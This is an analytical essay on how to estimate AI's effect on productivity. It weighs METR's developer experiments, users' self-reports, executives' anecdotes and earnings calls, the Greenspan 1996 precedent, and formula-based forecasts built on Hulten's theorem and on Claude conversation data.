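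Extrapolating from adopters could even underestimate AI's effect. Imas notes that experiments mostly find the largest gains among less experienced workers, while users tend to be better paid. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, AI raised the number of issues resolved per hour by about 15% on average and by 30 to 35% for less experienced agents. Receptionists may be a similar case. Only 7.6% of them use AI, 46 points below what one measure of exposure would predict, though such measures often disagree. Confidentiality rules or a lack of training may explain the gap.

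### METR's experiments with software developers

Randomly assigning when people use AI deals with much of the adopter problem, but it doesn't control who takes part or which tasks they bring. Two experiments by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, show how much this can matter.

Becker and colleagues ran the first between February and June 2025. In it, 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

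The developers Becker and colleagues studied were hard for AI to help. Their projects contained 1.1 million lines of code on average, they knew the code extremely well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. A developer starting a small new project could easily have had a different result. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to most developers.

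Recruitment may also have lowered the estimate. People who relied heavily on AI had a reason not to join, since they would have to work without it on half their tasks, and one participant later gave this as a reason not to return. The effect of task selection is less clear, because developers split their work into tasks of two hours or less where possible, and small, well-defined tasks suit both AI and experts working without it.

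The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can carry out a whole task by themselves. METR (2026) collected data on over 800 tasks from 57 developers working on 143 projects. The estimated change in task time was −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who had taken part before and −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for the 47 new developers, and both intervals include zero.

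By this time many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some refused to join METR's study. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

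METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speed-up, because the people and tasks missing from the data are those expected to gain the most. It also calls the data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025. But nobody measured the missing tasks, and some of the other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers who ran several agents at once could not easily tell how long each task had taken, and some developers' work differed in quality when they used AI.

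A simple calculation shows how large the error from withheld tasks could be. Suppose AI cuts the time by 50% on tasks that make up 40% of a developer's work, and by 10% on the rest. If the developer submits only the rest, the study finds a saving of 10%. The true saving is:

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%

The true saving in this example is equivalent to a 35% gain in output per hour, compared with 11% in the study. But METR's 30 to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, and the share of their work that those tasks make up is unknown. If it were 10%, the true saving in this example would be only 14%.

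The lower-bound argument also depends on developers knowing where AI helps, and the first experiment gives reason to doubt that they do. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, partly tests this. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. So developers had some idea where AI would help, though TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a large difference. TFD also estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing, and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data. Those assumptions are deliberately generous, but the true speed-up could still be higher, because the missing cases may be more favourable than any in the data.

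### Faster work and more valuable work

The 20-hour task that AI finishes in two hours may be work that nobody would have done by hand, like some of the extra code at Anthropic. If so, AI has not saved 18 hours.

METR (2026), in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, separates three measures of the gain, or "uplift". Old tasks are those people would do without AI, and new tasks are those they choose once they have it. Under some simplifying assumptions:

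uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

A hypothetical engineer writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight code changes in the same eight hours. The old day's work would now take six hours, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. The gain in value is somewhere in between. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, the gain is 41%.

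The range widens quickly as AI improves. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, while a document still takes an hour, the three figures are 67%, 124% and 200%. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". These tasks add much less value than their apparent time savings suggest. The ordering may not hold if people misjudge where AI helps, as the developers in the first experiment did.

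Usage logs record the tasks people bring to AI because they expect it to help, so estimates based on these logs may not apply to other tasks. Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic used conversations with Claude to estimate that it could raise productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They combined an 80% time saving per task with the share of work for which people regularly use Claude. METR thinks the result is probably too high. Someone may save 80% of the time on the memo they give to Claude, but not on every memo, invoice and report in the same official task category.

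METR also asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. One of METR's examples shows how speed can rise more than value. If a researcher spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the calculated speed is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times the old one, even if the website adds little value.

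Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Heavier users reported larger gains, so a sample with too many of them would overstate the average. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

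Company executives show a similar gap. Those surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues said AI had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but their estimates of its effect on revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6%. Weighting the firms to match the US economy hardly changes either figure, so the mix of firm sizes and industries does not explain the difference. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue will probably come later, and the executives' forecasts for 2026 are consistent with that. Another possibility is that executives, like developers, overestimate how much AI has helped.

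Very high productivity estimates can come from a very small group of workers. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had AI models estimate how long each piece of finished work would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. This is good evidence that a few people now produce code faster than anyone could by hand. But Epoch treats the figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. The contributors are also very unlike most workers, since they build a leading AI coding tool.

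### Which results get published, and when

Becker and colleagues list six earlier studies of AI and software development, all of which found gains of 21% to 65%. AI may well have helped in every case, but if researchers or companies are more likely to publish favorable results, the average published gain will be too high even when each study is honest.

Suppose AI saves 10% of the time, and many small studies each measure this with a standard error of 10 percentage points. (METR's estimate for its returning developers was slightly less precise.) If only statistically significant savings get published, a study has to find savings of about 20% or more. Roughly one in six will do so by chance, and their average estimate will be about 25%. Smaller studies would exaggerate the savings more. Companies evaluating their own tools have an additional reason to hold back disappointing results, and selective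 reporting is even more severe with individual success stories. Surprising negative results can also attract attention, as METR's slowdown did, so selective reporting does not always favour AI.

Publication delays usually work in the opposite direction. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when AI could do much more unaided. Better models, as well as exaggeration, may therefore explain some of the gap between modest experimental gains and large reported ones. By the time a careful experiment is published, many of its readers have moved on to other tools, and there is often little evidence about the newest ones except users' own reports.

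## Deciding how much weight anecdotes can bear

People who take users' reports about AI seriously often cite 1996, when the chairman of the US Federal Reserve trusted companies' stories over the official productivity figures and was largely right.

### Alan Greenspan in 1996

In mid-1996, when Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve (the Fed), unemployment was about 5.5% and falling. Many economists took this as a warning that inflation would soon rise. The Fed raises short-term interest rates when it expects higher inflation, and a substantial minority of its rate-setting committee wanted to do so, according to the St. Louis Fed's post *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026).

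Greenspan thought computers had changed the situation, because firms can pay higher wages without raising their prices if output per hour rises quickly. The official data showed no such rise. But companies investing in computers kept telling the Fed about remarkable efficiency gains, as Wiseman (2026) recounts in *’90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House*. Greenspan ordered the staff to review decades of productivity figures to see whether the figures made sense.

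The official data implied that output per hour in services fell by about 0.6% a year from 1977 to 1994. In legal services the implied fall was 2.8% a year, which would mean that an hour of legal work produced 38% less in 1994 than in 1977, even though law firms had bought computers in the meantime.

The staff also compared productivity with profits. Measured output per hour in sole proprietorships and partnerships, which earned nearly half of their income in services, had been falling since the 1970s, yet their owners' share of income had held up. Firms that really grew less efficient for two decades would mostly have lost money or closed. The official figures could be consistent only if these firms had raised their prices by 6.7% a year since 1976, compared with 4% for corporations. More likely, the price indexes overstated inflation in services, so the figures understated real output. If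 productivity in the declining service industries had been flat, national productivity growth would have been nearly half a percentage point a year higher.

In September 1996 Greenspan persuaded the committee to leave the interest rate at 5.25%. Over the next year inflation stayed low while unemployment kept falling, reaching 4.7% by December 1997. The economy grew by more than 4% a year from 1997 to 2000.

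Statisticians later raised their productivity estimates. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) shows that estimated productivity growth from 1989 to 1995 was 0.89% a year in the data available in September 1996, 1.40% in February 2000, and 1.51% in June 2026. The first estimates also showed annual productivity growth slowing from 3.4% to 0.4% between the third quarters of 1995 and 1996, while the revised data show it rising from 1.6% to 2.5%.

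Part of the increase came from a change in 1999, when statisticians started counting firms' spending on software as investment instead of as a current purchase. Suppose GDP without this spending grows from $100 to $102, and software spending grows from $1 to $1.30. Growth is 2% under the old rule and about 2.3% under the new one. The rule change has little to do with the prices of lawyers' services, so the staff had found at most part of the error.

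Greenspan's impressive success shows that anecdotes can be a good reason to check the statistics, which is a narrower conclusion than his admirers usually draw. The companies' stories prompted him to check, and the check produced separate evidence that the statistics were wrong. Even the latest estimate of productivity growth for 1989 to 1995, 1.51% a year, is hardly a boom. According to Karl Smith's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race*, an essay published by the Washington think tank CSIS, growth rose above 2% only in 1996 and reached 4.2% in 1999. So Greenspan was partly correcting the record of past growth and partly making a forecast that came true. Low inflation also had other causes, including falling trade barriers and high immigration.

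### The same argument about AI

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, has used Greenspan's example to argue for acting early on AI. In a December interview quoted in *Trump’s Fed chair pick argues there’s one key reason to lower rates* (2026), he said Greenspan had relied on "anecdotes and rather esoteric data".

In another interview in January, Warsh said the best companies would do "unimaginable" things within a year, but the gains would take a while to spread. Anecdotes had already begun to shift, and central bankers would have to "make a bet" on whether the economy was becoming much more productive, according to Market Realist's *Trump's Fed chair pick says AI can help reduce interest rates*. Warsh expected the gains to be "structurally disinflationary", meaning they would keep holding prices down, which would give the Fed room to cut rates. If the Fed waits for the statistics to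 confirm a boom, high interest rates may already have ended the boom.

Smith makes the same case from software. Smith writes that programmers now work almost exclusively with AI, and that there is "every reason to believe" that rapid productivity growth will spread to nearly every sector. But the experience of the 1990s cannot support that prediction, because Greenspan's staff had evidence about services themselves, whereas Smith extrapolates to other sectors from software alone.

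Critics of the comparison mostly dispute what it implies for interest rates. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, says Greenspan's insight was a reason not to raise rates, and that nobody was asking whether to cut them. The record supports this. The Fed raised its rate slightly in March 1997, did not cut it until the financial turmoil of late 1998, and then raised it from 4.75% to 6.5% in less than a year, starting in mid-1999. The economist Dario Perkins complains that Warsh and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, remember only the Greenspan of 1995 and 1996. Smith in effect replies with an earlier case, in which Greenspan kept cutting rates through 1992 because the official picture looked wrong. But unemployment peaked above 7.5% that year, which was a good reason to cut rates anyway.

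Others object that expected gains can raise demand before they raise supply. Companies that expect gains from AI borrow now to build data centres, and workers who expect higher pay save less. Both push interest rates up. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, therefore concluded that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, argued in November that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates even if inflation fell, as Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. Demand from data-centre construction has already made chips and electronic components more expensive, and in October smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record.

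Many academic economists expected little effect in either direction. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook* cites a poll of 45 of them, in which almost 60% thought AI would lower inflation and the neutral interest rate (the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy) by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years.

Barr and Jefferson can accept every company's story and still oppose a rate cut. Estimating AI's effect on the economy depends on a separate question, whether the gains are already there, and the two sides are closer on it than the argument over rates suggests. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, hears from many companies that are investing in AI and has seen it speed up coding, but says in the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that a lasting rise in national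 productivity growth is "not yet clear". Warsh has also become more careful, and warned at the Senate hearing in April against policy bets without better data, according to Asianet Newsable. In an August speech, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) said that the Fed should not rely on "stale or inaccurate data", which fits the January argument, but also that it should not rely on isolated data points, and most anecdotes are isolated data points.

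It is also unclear whether official statistics are as likely to miss a boom now as they were in 1996. Fay thinks the risk is lower because statisticians have become much better at measuring intangible investment (*AI-Driven Productivity Gains Will Be Hard to Quantify*). That is probably true of software, which now counts as investment, but less true of free AI services and pay-per-use models, which the accounts still measure badly.

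### When a story is evidence

An anecdote supports a claim only if people would be more likely to hear it when the claim is true than when it is false. If they would be twice as likely, the odds in favour of the claim should double. If they would be just as likely to hear it when the claim is false, the odds should not change, however striking the story is.

Suppose 5,000 firms use AI, and either 10% or 50% of them have become more productive. A conference organiser looking for 20 successful firms to speak will find them easily whether there are 500 or 2,500, so the audience will hear 20 success stories either way and learn nothing about which percentage is right. Now suppose the organiser instead picks 20 firms at random, and 10 of them report real gains. That result is about 27,000 times more likely if 50% of all firms have gained than if 10% have.

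The number of stories that firms volunteer can indicate how many firms have succeeded with AI only if we know how readily successful firms talk. Twenty stories could come from 500 successful firms if 4% of them talk, or from 2,500 if 0.8% do. A growing number of stories may also mean only that AI has become a more popular subject. An account that millions of people read, such as the entrepreneur Matt Shumer's essay about AI taking over his own technical work, is still one case.

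The Fed itself recently collected such anecdotes. Reuters' *Warsh to attend Fed jobs and productivity task force hearing* (2026) reports that Warsh has set up a task force on productivity and jobs and planned to attend its November hearing in the San Francisco Bay Area to hear from "a broad range" of people. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists the task force's leaders as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an economist on leave at Anthropic and a Microsoft executive. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports what several chief executives told Warsh, and some of their statements are much stronger evidence than others.

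Max Levchin of the lending company Affirm said that AI had made its engineers five times more productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80%. These are probably the same claim, since engineers who build five times as many features for the same pay build each one at a fifth of the cost, ignoring what Affirm pays for AI. Even if the claim is exactly right, it is weak evidence about the wider economy, because a software-heavy company could easily report such a gain whether AI was adding 0.1 or 3 percentage points a year to national growth.

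Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said that the number of new businesses launching on its platform each week had doubled in a year, a surge unprecedented in the company's 15 years. This is better evidence because it counts all new businesses on the platform and compares them with a year earlier. A doubling would be surprising if nothing had changed, but AI may not be the only reason for it, and the new businesses may be tiny or may have chosen Stripe over a competitor. It would help to know how many still have customers a year later.

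Erik Wexler of Providence, a large non-profit health system, said that AI tools for transcribing appointments save some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. Because this describes only some physicians, it doesn't establish the average saving. If one physician in ten saves three hours and the rest save 15 minutes, the average is about half an hour, but the statement is also consistent with an average of two hours.

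Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, because people have less reason to make them unless they believe them. Andreessen told the same conference that both utopians and doomers would be disappointed by AI's economic impact. This is more informative from a technology investor than another success story would be. But he blames regulation for holding back health care, education and housing, and technology investors often have an interest in less regulation.

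The same test applies to the Greenspan story, which people retell because Greenspan turned out to be right. To judge whether central bankers should trust their impressions over the data, we would also have to count the times they did so and were wrong. Warsh's warning about inflation may be one example. As a Fed governor after the 2007–2009 recession, when unemployment was above 9%, Warsh warned that inflation would soon accelerate, but it did not.

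### What executives tell investors

Earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies discuss results with investors, contain far more business anecdotes. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used an AI model to search about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 US firms, covering 2000 to 2025, for sentences about productivity and AI. Almost no sentences about productivity mentioned AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but about 15% did by the end of 2025.

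But about 95% of these sentences are about gains that executives expect in the future. The two figures imply that fewer than one in a hundred sentences about productivity described a gain that AI had already produced. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, also reports that the future share has held steady since 2023. If large gains had begun in 2024 and 2025, executives would probably have spent more of their time describing them. The steady share is only weak evidence against such gains, because companies that finish one AI project usually have another to announce.

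The optimism of the statements is even less informative. Lichtenberg reports that executives describe productivity as rising in 95% of the AI-related sentences, but also in 75% of the others. (The trade publication CIO Dive instead reports that 75% of the other sentences concern the future.) Executives who usually describe productivity as rising would probably say the same about AI whether it was working well or badly.

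Executives' statements about AI are selected in several ways. Only listed companies hold earnings calls, so small private firms are missing. Executives also have more reason to mention a promising AI project than a failed one, especially if competitors are talking about theirs. A vague promise is safer for them than a number that analysts can check the following quarter. *Fortune 500 Earnings Calls* summarises Goldman Sachs research which found that only 10% of the companies that discussed AI put a figure on its effect in specific uses, and 1% on its effect on earnings. Executives' claims that AI caused layoffs need similar caution, since investors may prefer that explanation to weak sales.

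Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also ask firms that have nothing to report. *Fortune 500 Earnings Calls* also cites a study of 6,000 executives in four countries, nearly 90% of whom said that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. Earnings calls alone would not have suggested this. AI was much less capable for much of that period than it is now, so the figure does not rule out large recent gains. Surveys can also be repeated with the same questions, which makes them better than a new batch of stories for tracking change over time. *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, for instance, describes the St. Louis Fed's quarterly survey of businesses in its region.

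Aakash Kalyani, one of the economists behind the earnings-call study, prefers another check: "We trust what people do, not what they say." Firms that talk positively about AI have also increased their research spending and investment, a link the team did not find when it first looked in 2024. Investment is costly, so it is good evidence that executives mean what they say, but it does not show that they are right. A related San Francisco Fed study found that the extra investment was concentrated among the largest technology companies building AI infrastructure. Those companies would invest heavily if they expected strong demand for AI, even if their customers had not yet become more productive.

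### What anecdotes do well

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Andreessen said that slow-changing sectors such as health care "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". If Wexler's account is accurate, at least one kind of medical paperwork can shrink quickly under existing rules. This leaves open whether health care as a whole will change quickly, but anyone whose forecast assumes that AI will save no time there has to explain the Providence case.

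Anecdotes can also suggest how a gain comes about, or why it fails to. Brown reports that startups are more willing than established companies to let AI develop products and fix bugs on its own. If so, old habits and internal controls may be holding back the gains in large firms. Researchers could test this by comparing young and old firms that use the same tools. Serdar Ozkan, another of the earnings-call researchers, says that marketing material becomes less valuable when everyone can produce it easily. A firm's earnings may therefore rise by less than the increase in output it describes. Lichtenberg presents this as a gain that disappears from the statistics, but that happens only if the deflator misses the fall in price.

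Anecdotes may be most valuable as Greenspan used them, as a reason to look for faults in the statistics. This requires working out what else should be true if the story is right. If doctors at Providence really save hours a day, they should be seeing more patients, working shorter hours or spending longer with each patient. The health system's own records could show which. If they showed many more patients treated equally well in the same hours, but official figures for the same hospitals showed no rise in output per hour, there would be good reason to suspect the official figures. If none of the three had changed, it would be more likely that the doctors had saved less time than they thought, or had spent it on other work.

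## Adding up: what a gain in one sector is worth to the whole economy

Even a well-measured sector gain has to be multiplied by the sector's weight in the economy. Most economists take this weight from a theorem Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Their estimates of AI's effect still differ by a factor of ten or more because they put different numbers into much the same formula.

### Hulten's theorem

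For small changes, the percentage gain in a country's TFP is the sum of the percentage gains in each sector's TFP, with each sector weighted by its sales relative to GDP:

Δ ln TFP ≈ Σ (sales of sector i ÷ GDP) × Δ ln TFP of sector i

The symbol Δ ln means the change in the natural logarithm, which for small changes is almost the same as the percentage change. Economists call the ratio of sales to GDP the Domar weight.

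Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on a sector's output, and the sector can now make the same output with 1% fewer resources. That frees $1 billion of labour, capital and materials. In a competitive economy, where these resources go next makes little difference, because the last hour of work is worth about the same everywhere. The country therefore gains about $1 billion of output, whatever the sector makes.

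Domar weights add up to more than 100%, because sales include what firms sell to one another. In the earlier example, the software firm has sales of $10 million and its cloud supplier has sales of $3 million. Together they contribute $10 million to GDP, so their weights are 100% and 30%. If the supplier gets 10% more out of its staff and machines, the software firm has 10% more computing to work with. Computing is 30% of the software firm's costs, so its output rises by about 3%. If the software firm also gets 10% more out of everything it uses, the total gain is about 13%.

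A value-added weight gives the same answer if the productivity figure is also based on value added. When the software firm's output rises from $10 million to $11 million and its cloud bill stays at $3 million, its value added rises from $7 million to $8 million, or 14.3%. Its share of GDP is 70%, and 70% of 14.3% is 10%. Multiplying the 14.3% by the sales weight of 1.0, an easy mistake to make with published industry data, would overstate the gain by almost half.

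The theorem holds to first order in an efficient economy for any technology with constant returns, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, as Korinek and colleagues note. Efficiency requires, among other things, that prices match costs and that labour and capital can move to where they are worth most. Software and cloud companies often charge far more than it costs them to serve one more customer, so a gain that draws workers into those companies, or pushes them out, can change GDP by more or less than the formula implies. The formula also holds the weights fixed, which is reasonable for a gain of a few percent but not when a task becomes five times as fast.

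The result is a gain in TFP, and GDP usually rises by more because firms invest in response. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, TFP in 2030 is 3.1% higher than it would have been without AI, while GDP is 8.3% higher. Most of the difference comes from a capital stock that is 13.8% larger. They assume that firms can add capital more easily than past saving rates suggest, because computing equipment takes only a year or two to build and investors worldwide can pay for it.

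### The task-based formula

Acemoglu applied the theorem to tasks instead of sectors, so that results from experiments could go straight into it:

TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where using AI pays × average saving in labour costs × labour's share of the costs

The last term is there because a task also takes equipment and office space, which AI doesn't save. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence. MIT Stone Center sets the two side by side:

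| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Exposure causes the largest part of the gap. If Acemoglu had used 60% for exposure and changed nothing else, the result would have been 2.0%. Changing only the share of tasks where AI pays would have given 1.4%, and changing only the cost saving would have given 1.0%. (The difference in labour's share is hardly a disagreement at all, since Aghion and Bunel say they kept Acemoglu's value.)

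The two exposure figures come from different definitions. The 20% goes back to a study of which tasks a language model could significantly speed up. The 60% comes from a study based on the abilities a job requires. That study doesn't give a share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel assume the share of GDP is similar, which would be wrong if exposed tasks were concentrated in a few sectors. A third study, also based on tasks, found 18.5% for advanced countries. Nearly half of the tenfold gap (in logarithms, where ratios add up) is therefore a disagreement about what counts as exposed, which better evidence on how well AI works would not settle.

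Both figures for where AI is profitable come from one study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. It found that at current costs, US firms would benefit from using AI in 23% of the relevant tasks. Using that number for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI won't get cheaper. Aghion and Bunel instead assume that computing costs fall 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within ten years. If costs fell 50% a year, the share would be about 80%.

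Prices since then support their assumption. The launch prices of leading language models fell by about 24.5% a year between 2023 and 2026, before adjusting for quality. But the cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens it uses, and an agent that works for hours uses far more than a chat does. It is also unclear whether a curve estimated for image recognition applies to contracts or computer code.

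Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth, depending on whether they combine the lowest or the highest plausible inputs. Their central estimate is 0.68. They also tried a method that needs none of these inputs, by assuming that AI would raise growth as much as earlier technologies did. Growth would rise by 0.8 points a year if AI matched computers in the United States after 1995, and by 1.3 points if it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s. The similarity of these results to 0.68 gives some support to their inputs, but a high answer was likely because they compared AI with two of the most successful technologies in history.

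Korinek and colleagues use a closely related formula. They multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the share of cases in which people use it, by the gain in each case, and by labour's share of income. They measure the gain in logarithms, so the table also gives the equivalent cut in costs for comparison with the 27% and 40% above.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
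| Tasks affected by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of cases done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per case, in logs | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Equivalent cut in costs | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| The same, per year | 0.12 points | 0.51 points | 2.10 points |

MIT Stone Center calculated the annual figures by spreading each gain over six years. The modest scenario has almost the same inputs and total as Acemoglu's estimate, but reaches that total in six years instead of ten. The product of the inputs is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Greater use contributes a factor of 3, a larger gain per case about 2.7, and a wider range of tasks 2.5, so no single input accounts for most of the difference.

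These 2030 values are assumptions, but the starting point comes from data. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14% of tasks and that people use it in 10% of cases, with a gain of 0.30 to 0.45 in logs. Multiplying these three estimates together, and then by labour's 60% share, implies that AI had raised US TFP by a total of 0.25 to 0.38% by then. They call the 14% conservative because they give half weight to work in which AI only assists, count tasks with little AI use as zero, and rely on data from late 2025.

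The formula also limits how much improvements in AI could raise productivity without wider use. If AI did the work for free, saving 100% of the labour costs, Acemoglu's other inputs would imply a TFP gain of 2.5% over ten years, or about a quarter of a point a year. Anyone who expects a much larger gain has to argue that AI will spread to more tasks, speed up the discovery of new ideas, or lead people to do far more of the work that AI makes cheaper.

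### The experiments behind the cost saving

The 27% is based on two experiments and the 40% on three. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reviews all three.

In the writing experiment, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half took about 40% less time, and their work was about 18% higher in quality. The customer-support figure comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond's study of 5,172 agents. In the version that both forecasts used, the gain was 14% in the first month and settled at 25 to 30% after a few months. In the coding experiment, by Sida Peng and colleagues, programmers with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot finished a set task 55.8% faster.

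Acemoglu left out the coding experiment, according to Aghion and Bunel, because its task was too narrow, and averaged the other two:

(40% + 14%) ÷ 2 = 27%

Aghion and Bunel put the coding experiment back and used the later figure for customer support:

(56% + 40% + 25%) ÷ 3 = 40%

With the 14% figure for customer support, their average would have been 37%. The averages also mix time saved with extra output per hour, although someone who takes 40% less time produces 67% more per hour. The mixing makes little difference here. If every result is expressed as time saved, the averages are about 26% and 39%.

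Acemoglu's doubts about the coding experiment have held up fairly well. Fruits and Stout describe three later experiments with nearly 5,000 developers doing their ordinary jobs, in which access to AI raised the number of tasks completed per week by 26%. Replacing the 56% with this figure lowers Aghion and Bunel's average to 30% and their ten-year gain from 6.8% to 5.2%.

A greater concern is that both forecasts apply an average from writing, support chats and coding to every exposed task, including bookkeeping, teaching and legal work. Conversable Economist warns against this because the jobs studied are not a random selection. In a randomised trial, law students with AI completed complex assignments 50 to 130% faster, a time saving of 33 to 57%. Accountants who used AI supported 18% more clients a week, a time saving of about 15% per client, but that study didn't assign AI at random, so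 the difference may partly reflect which accountants chose to use it.

These results fall on both sides of the 27% and 40%, so the original averages were not bad guesses for office work with the AI of that time. They are much weaker evidence about how much current models save, or about exposed tasks that people do away from a desk.

### Estimates from Claude conversations

The estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that METR considers too high comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which uses 100,000 conversations between users and Claude instead of the few experiments. For each conversation, Claude estimated how long the work would have taken a competent professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI saved about 80% of the time. In one extreme case,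 users spent 11 minutes developing a school curriculum that Claude estimated would have taken a person four and a half hours.

Tamkin and McCrory matched each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Claude then estimated what share of their time workers in each occupation spend on each task. Tamkin and McCrory multiplied the gain on each task by that share and by the occupation's share of US wages, and counted the gain as zero for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. The sum, spread over ten years, is an increase of 1.8 percentage points a year in economy-wide labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points in TFP growth.

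An 80% time saving makes work five times as fast, which is a gain of 1.6 in logarithms. If this happened to 11% of the country's paid work, the result would be an increase of roughly 1.8 points a year for ten years. In Acemoglu's estimate, AI affects 4.6% of work (20% × 23%) and makes it 27% cheaper. The size of the saving accounts for most of the gap between these two estimates, but not for most of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's.

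The evidence is also thinnest here. Anthropic tested how well Claude could estimate the time needed for 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable, but the test covered only software, and the forecast relies on similar estimates for the work of lawyers, managers and teachers. Claude also had no data on what users did after the conversation ended, such as checking or rewriting the answer. Randomised trials have mostly found smaller time savings, and some found none.

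The estimate is also pushed up by two other assumptions. The first is that everyone in the economy will be using AI for these tasks within ten years. The second, which METR criticises, is that the tasks people bring to Claude are typical of all tasks of the same kind. Assuming that AI stays at its 2025 level for the whole decade pushes the estimate down. The formula for small changes is also unreliable for a gain this large. If people kept doing all tasks in the same proportions as before, making 11% of work five times as fast would raise output per hour by about 10%, half of what the logarithms give.

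Software developers supply 19% of the total gain, or about 0.34 points a year, more than three times as much as the next occupation, general and operations managers. The remaining 1.46 points come from occupations in which nobody had tested Claude's time estimates, so the evidence from software directly supports only about a fifth of the national figure.

In January 2026 Anthropic revised the estimate to account for tasks that Claude fails. In ordinary conversations, Claude succeeded at 66 to 70% of tasks, depending on how much education the tasks required. When businesses sent Claude single requests through their own software, the success rate was about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and 45% for tasks that would take five hours or more. The adjustment lowered the estimated gain from 1.8 points a year to about 1.0.

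The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* gives the revised range as 1.0 to 1.2 points, or 0.6 to 0.8 after also allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up. Multiplying 1.8 by the two sets of success rates gives about the first range. The revision makes the estimate more realistic for the models of late 2025, but the same selection of tasks may make the success rates too high for work in general, and they may be too low for newer models.

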